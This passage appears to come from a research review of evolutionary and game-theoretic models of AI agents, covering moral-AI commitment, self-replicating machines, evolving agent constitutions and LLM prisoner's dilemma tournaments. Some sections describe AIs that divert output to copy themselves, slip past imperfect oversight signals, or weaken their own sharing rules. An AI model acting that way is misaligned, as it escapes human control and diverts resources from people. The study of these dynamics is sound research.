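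The paper's example uses the standard payoffs, except that conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. As a result, without AI, everyone defects if conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population.

A moral AI removes the doubt about what its user will do. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI will cooperate with it, because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them and exploiting the other player is worth 5. By choosing the moral AI, a conditional cooperator thus gains 5 units of utility (6 instead of 1) whenever the opponent is a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI. Against a selfish opponent, the choice loses 1 unit (0 instead of 1), and against another moral AI it makes no difference. If conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population and a fraction *m* of them already use the moral AI, choosing it is worthwhile when

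5*x*(1 − *m*) > 1 − *x*

The first person to adopt it gains if *x* is above 1/6. As more adopt it, fewer conditional cooperators are left to win over, and adoption stops when the two sides are equal. Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because it would stop them from exploiting others. These are the results for several values of *x*:

| Share of conditional cooperators | Fraction of them using moral AI | Their average points | Selfish people's average points |
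|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| **30%** | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| **20%** | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| **1/6 or less** | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, both types earn more than the 1 point they would get without AI. But selfish people gain more, so the share of conditional cooperators falls, and demand for the moral AI falls with it. Once the share reaches 1/6, nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without AI, both types would have earned the same and the share would have stayed at 40%. Ao and Wu call moral AI "self-liquidating". The share falls to 1/6 in any mixed population that starts above that level.

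This agrees with the theorem that no type can beat selfish players when preferences are hidden. A selfish person can always pick the AI that a conditional cooperator would pick, then defect whenever that AI allows it. If preferences themselves were visible, conditional cooperators could defect against selfish people, but a moral AI has to cooperate with everyone. A more selective commitment might avoid this problem. Ao and Wu cite Tennenholtz (2004), in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. These programs can sustain mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

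The model also complicates an argument in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Ao and Wu summarise it, AIs with fewer moral constraints may have a competitive advantage because they can behave responsibly when that is useful and still have other profitable options. In Ao and Wu's model, people want the moral AI because it is constrained, and it disappears only because its users become rarer.

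### Hidden choices, leaky constraints and the right to refuse

In a first extension, each player sees the opponent's AI only with probability ρ. The share of conditional cooperators at which people stop using the moral AI then rises from 1/6 to 1/(6ρ), as long as ρ is above 1/3. If players see the other's AI half the time, for example, conditional cooperators stop declining at a third of the population. Fewer people commit to the moral AI when opponents often don't see it, so fewer expose themselves to exploitation.

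Occasional failures of the constraint have the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to choose in 10% of games, and opponents cannot tell when. Conditional cooperators still trust the moral AI enough to cooperate, and its users can sometimes defend themselves against an unconstrained opponent. They therefore keep using it until their share falls to 15.5%, slightly below 1/6. With these payoffs, the result holds only for failure rates below 1/3.

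Letting people refuse to play after seeing the other player's AI changes the outcome most. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who does not. All players earn 3 points, so selection favours neither type.

Other equilibria still favour selfish people. Suppose a refusal gives both players 0.5 points, and 10% of the population are conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators could all use the moral AI and refuse unconstrained opponents, while selfish people use unconstrained AIs and defect against each other. Conditional cooperators then average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 points, and selfish people average 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. Refusal lets the share of conditional cooperators keep falling below 1/6, where the decline would otherwise have stopped.

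### Where the agent's mistakes would enter

In this model, the human users optimise. They know the population shares, predict how others will respond to each AI and choose accordingly. The moral AI needs no judgement. An unconstrained AI needs none either if its user tells it what to do, but Ao and Wu also allow users to describe their preferences and beliefs and leave the choice to the AI, which then has to find the best response for them.

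One plausible mistake is for a selfish user's agent to cooperate. GPT-4o did this as first player even after Lu and colleagues had trained it to be selfish. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 20 personas, from a generous 50-year-old to a charming man "always profit focused". The models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs against GPT-4.1 mini. Phi4 and Ministral 3B cooperated in every round of most games, whatever their persona. Cooperation can be a selfish best response in a repeated game, so this is only weak evidence that the models ignored their instructions.

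Such a mistake could stop the decline of cooperative preferences in Ao and Wu's model. Suppose, for example, that 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, and that selfish people's agents defect against unconstrained AIs but sometimes cooperate with a moral AI. If these agents cooperate with the moral AI more than about 54% of the time, selfish people would earn more by using it themselves, because other selfish people's agents would then sometimes cooperate with them. Enough selfish people would switch that they and the conditional cooperators would earn the same, and selection would no longer favour selfishness. The decline therefore depends on selfish people having agents that reliably exploit others.

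### Evolving constitutions

In Chassang (2026), *Interactive Alignment*, selection acts on the agents' own principles. Humans write each agent's first constitution, a short list of rules, and have no control after that. The agents grow barley or hops and must trade with each other to brew beer. Each agent divides its beer between humans and expansion. Agents that invest more in expansion take over more farms, and the new farms inherit their constitution, so sharing with humans is always a handicap.

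Agents see each other's constitutions before trading, so they can protect the sharing rule by refusing to trade with agents that lack it. But a rule against trading with selfish agents also needs enforcement, and so does the rule that enforces it. In any finite chain of such rules, no agent checks for the last one, so agents can drop it without losing trade. Then no agent checks for the rule before it, and so on back to the sharing rule.

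Chassang's solution is a recursive rule under which agents, called enforcers, refuse any partner whose constitution lacks the same rule. A rare mutant can then trade only with other mutants and dies out. This works only while mutants are rare. If enforcers give half their beer to humans, selfish agents expand faster than enforcers once they make up more than a third of the population. With a finite population and repeated mutations, selfishness predominates in the long run. In a population of ten, the model spends about 512 times as long in the all-selfish state as in the all-enforcer state.

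Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, who share and enforce only when they are a large majority and otherwise act like selfish agents, so they do not put themselves at a disadvantage when they are losing. In the two-type model with very rare mutations, and under some conditions on when they start sharing, the population spends at least half its time in the all-pragmatic state.

To test these predictions, Chassang ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution:

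| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share only** | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| **Share, refuse non-sharers** | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| **Recursive enforcement** | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic enforcement** | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Recursive enforcement raised the share that humans received but hardly changed the amount, because refused trades reduced total production. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions, falling to about 6% by the last 20 rounds under the first three. Selection caused only part of this decline. For each farm, the model also had a 25% chance each round of rewriting one principle from scratch, and it is easier to weaken a principle by accident than to restore it.

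The agents in this model do not need to predict how others will behave. Chassang describes them as mechanical, in that they follow inherited rules and the prospect of future punishment does not deter them. If a language model were such an agent, misreading its constitution or rewriting it badly would matter much more than the prediction errors that lower its score in a stag hunt.

### Machines that make machines

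In the model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), humans remain in charge, but the outcome is still worse. Firms own machines, and the AI inside each machine decides how to split the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. The new machines carry the same AI, so an AI that diverts slightly too much output to building machines copies itself faster.

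If buyers can see exactly how each AI is programmed, machines that build too many machines sell at a low price, so profit-seeking firms deploy fewer of them and they die out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of performance, the only stable outcome is that machines produce nothing but machines and people consume nothing. This holds for any imperfect signal, however accurate.

As an AI's misalignment gets smaller, its reproductive advantage shrinks in proportion, but the market penalty shrinks much faster because buyers rarely detect tiny deviations. For example, if the penalty shrank with the square of the misalignment, an AI with a tenth of the misalignment would have a tenth of the advantage and a hundredth of the penalty. Some deviation is therefore always small enough to spread, and further deviations can build on it.

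Firms and consumers optimise perfectly in this model, and the AI executes its program. The AI's owners lack information, so better decision-making would not help. Visibility in this model, as in Chassang's farming game, lets others act against the agents that would otherwise take over. In Ao and Wu's model, visibility instead makes commitment more attractive and so exposes more conditional cooperators to exploitation.

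### Tournaments with reproduction by score

Researchers can also skip preferences, let language models play and give the high scorers more copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Most began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten programmed strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Everyone played everyone else, and each strategy's population was then updated over five phases with this rule:

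new copies = old copies × (score ÷ average score)²

Here, a strategy's score is its points per move, and the average counts each strategy once, however many copies it has. A strategy with two copies that scores 20% above average gets 2 × 1.44 = 2.88 copies, which rounds to three. The program then adds or removes copies to restore the total.

The prompt told the models to maximise their total score and gave the chance that the match would end after each round. The table shows the three main tournaments with the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini:

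| Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | Gemini copies at end | GPT-4o-mini cooperated | GPT-4o-mini copies at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85.2% | 2 | 87.6% | 3 |
| **25%** | 76.8% | 2 | 87.1% | 2 |
| **75%** | 2.2% | 16 | 95.7% | 0 |

A best response requires the shift Gemini made. Against grim trigger, when the chance of ending is 10%, permanent cooperation earns about 30 points on average and defecting at once earns 14. When the chance is 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.3. GPT-4o-mini did not adjust in this way. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to "foster trust" in case the game continued. GPT-4o-mini had disappeared by the third phase.

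One of the programmed strategies estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response to the most likely one. It finished first in the 10% tournament, with seven copies, but died out in the 75% tournament, where matches averaged 1.3 rounds and it had little chance to learn its opponent's strategy.

A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time, but they differed in how they responded to defection. After cooperating with an opponent who defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini ended with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three. Forgiveness alone does not explain GPT-4o-mini's decline, because Claude was more forgiving and still grew.

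These results are weak evidence about current models. All five models in the tournaments were small or are now old, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The update rule also rounds away small differences in score. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. No population changed in the 25% tournament with the newer models. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as an "equilibrium sweet spot", but rounding could have produced it.

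### Selection among strategies from one model

In other experiments, all the competing agents come from the same model, so selection acts on the strategies it writes. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game in which one agent can give up resources so that another receives twice as much. The two never meet again, so giving benefits the donor only if later partners reward a good record. After 12 rounds, the six richest of the 12 agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations.

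Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, those of GPT-4o became less generous, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. The Claude groups became more generous in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Generosity may need a minimum level of initial cooperation to grow, but five runs are too few to establish this. The experiment never mixed the models, so it cannot show whether generosity would last in Claude groups that included GPT-4o agents.

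*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into programs. Twelve agents, each with one of these attitudes, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and the process continued until all the agents had the same attitude.

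When the attitudes started in equal numbers, the aggressive one won 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs made no difference. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies won 12% of runs under the standard prompt, but 60% when the program also reversed 10% of all moves at random. Noise is especially damaging to cooperators when they are in the minority, as the threshold for unreliable conditional cooperators would suggest.

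The model writes the programs before the first round, so it cannot misjudge a payoff table or favour an option for its letter during play. The experiment therefore measures how well models design strategies, which may differ from how well they play.

### Measuring behaviour instead of assuming it

These experiments suggest an alternative to indirect evolution. Researchers can have every type of agent play every other, record the average payoffs in a table and calculate which types would spread. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) does this with three types of Kimi-K2 agent in games where players submit programs, using the replicator equation for the calculation. In one game, a single type tended to take over from almost any starting mix.

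The method does not require agents to best-respond, have correct beliefs or even have preferences. If an agent loses points because it tends to pick whichever option is labelled A, the table already includes the loss. This is an advantage over a theory that leaves mistakes out, because language models' mistakes are often systematic.

The disadvantage of a payoff table is that it describes only the setting in which the researchers measured it, whereas a correct theory of what agents want and how well they pursue it also applies to new games. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than Gemini, so those payoffs gave no reason to expect GPT-4o-mini to vanish when matches became shorter. Someone could have predicted this from knowing that Gemini adjusted its play to maximise points and that GPT-4o-mini cooperated regardless.

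Even multiplying the payoffs can make a table misleading. Han and colleagues compared their five commercial models with a standard model of selection in finite populations, in which larger payoffs strengthen selection and make defection more dominant. But the language models became more cooperative on average as payoffs grew towards ordinary whole numbers. The comparison is between evolving rules and fixed agents, so it tests neither, but it shows that researchers would have to measure behaviour again at each payoff scale.

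Direct selection also requires a rule for which agents reproduce. Tournaments use points, but users and developers may choose agents for other reasons. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people can select for docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market would not necessarily favour selfish AI. It agrees with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Vallinder and Hughes interpret each new generation as users or companies replacing underperforming agents. This would resemble selection by points only if users could tell which agents underperform, and participants in Anthropic's marketplace experiment mostly could not.

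### What people expect from AI opponents

A disposition can change how others play only through what they believe. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, measured such beliefs with 72 students in April 2024. The students played a three-player beauty contest with a £3 prize for the winner, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

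The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. The share who guessed zero, the equilibrium, was 4% against people and 15% against the models. Of the 11 students who guessed zero against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize. Some of the difference may come from practice, because the contest against the models always came later. Without the one session in which students had played the comparison round first, the difference in average guesses shrank from 6 to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

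The students who expected equilibrium play were wrong, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50. The error happened to be harmless, because any guess below 50 would have beaten them. Even a guess of zero would have won, since two-thirds of the average would have been about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50.

In other games, the same expectations could turn a helpful disposition into a harmful one. In the hawk-dove game, always playing hawk helps a player only if opponents expect it and play dove. If they expect an AI to be cooperative, their best response is to play hawk, and when the AI also plays hawk, both sides lose a point.
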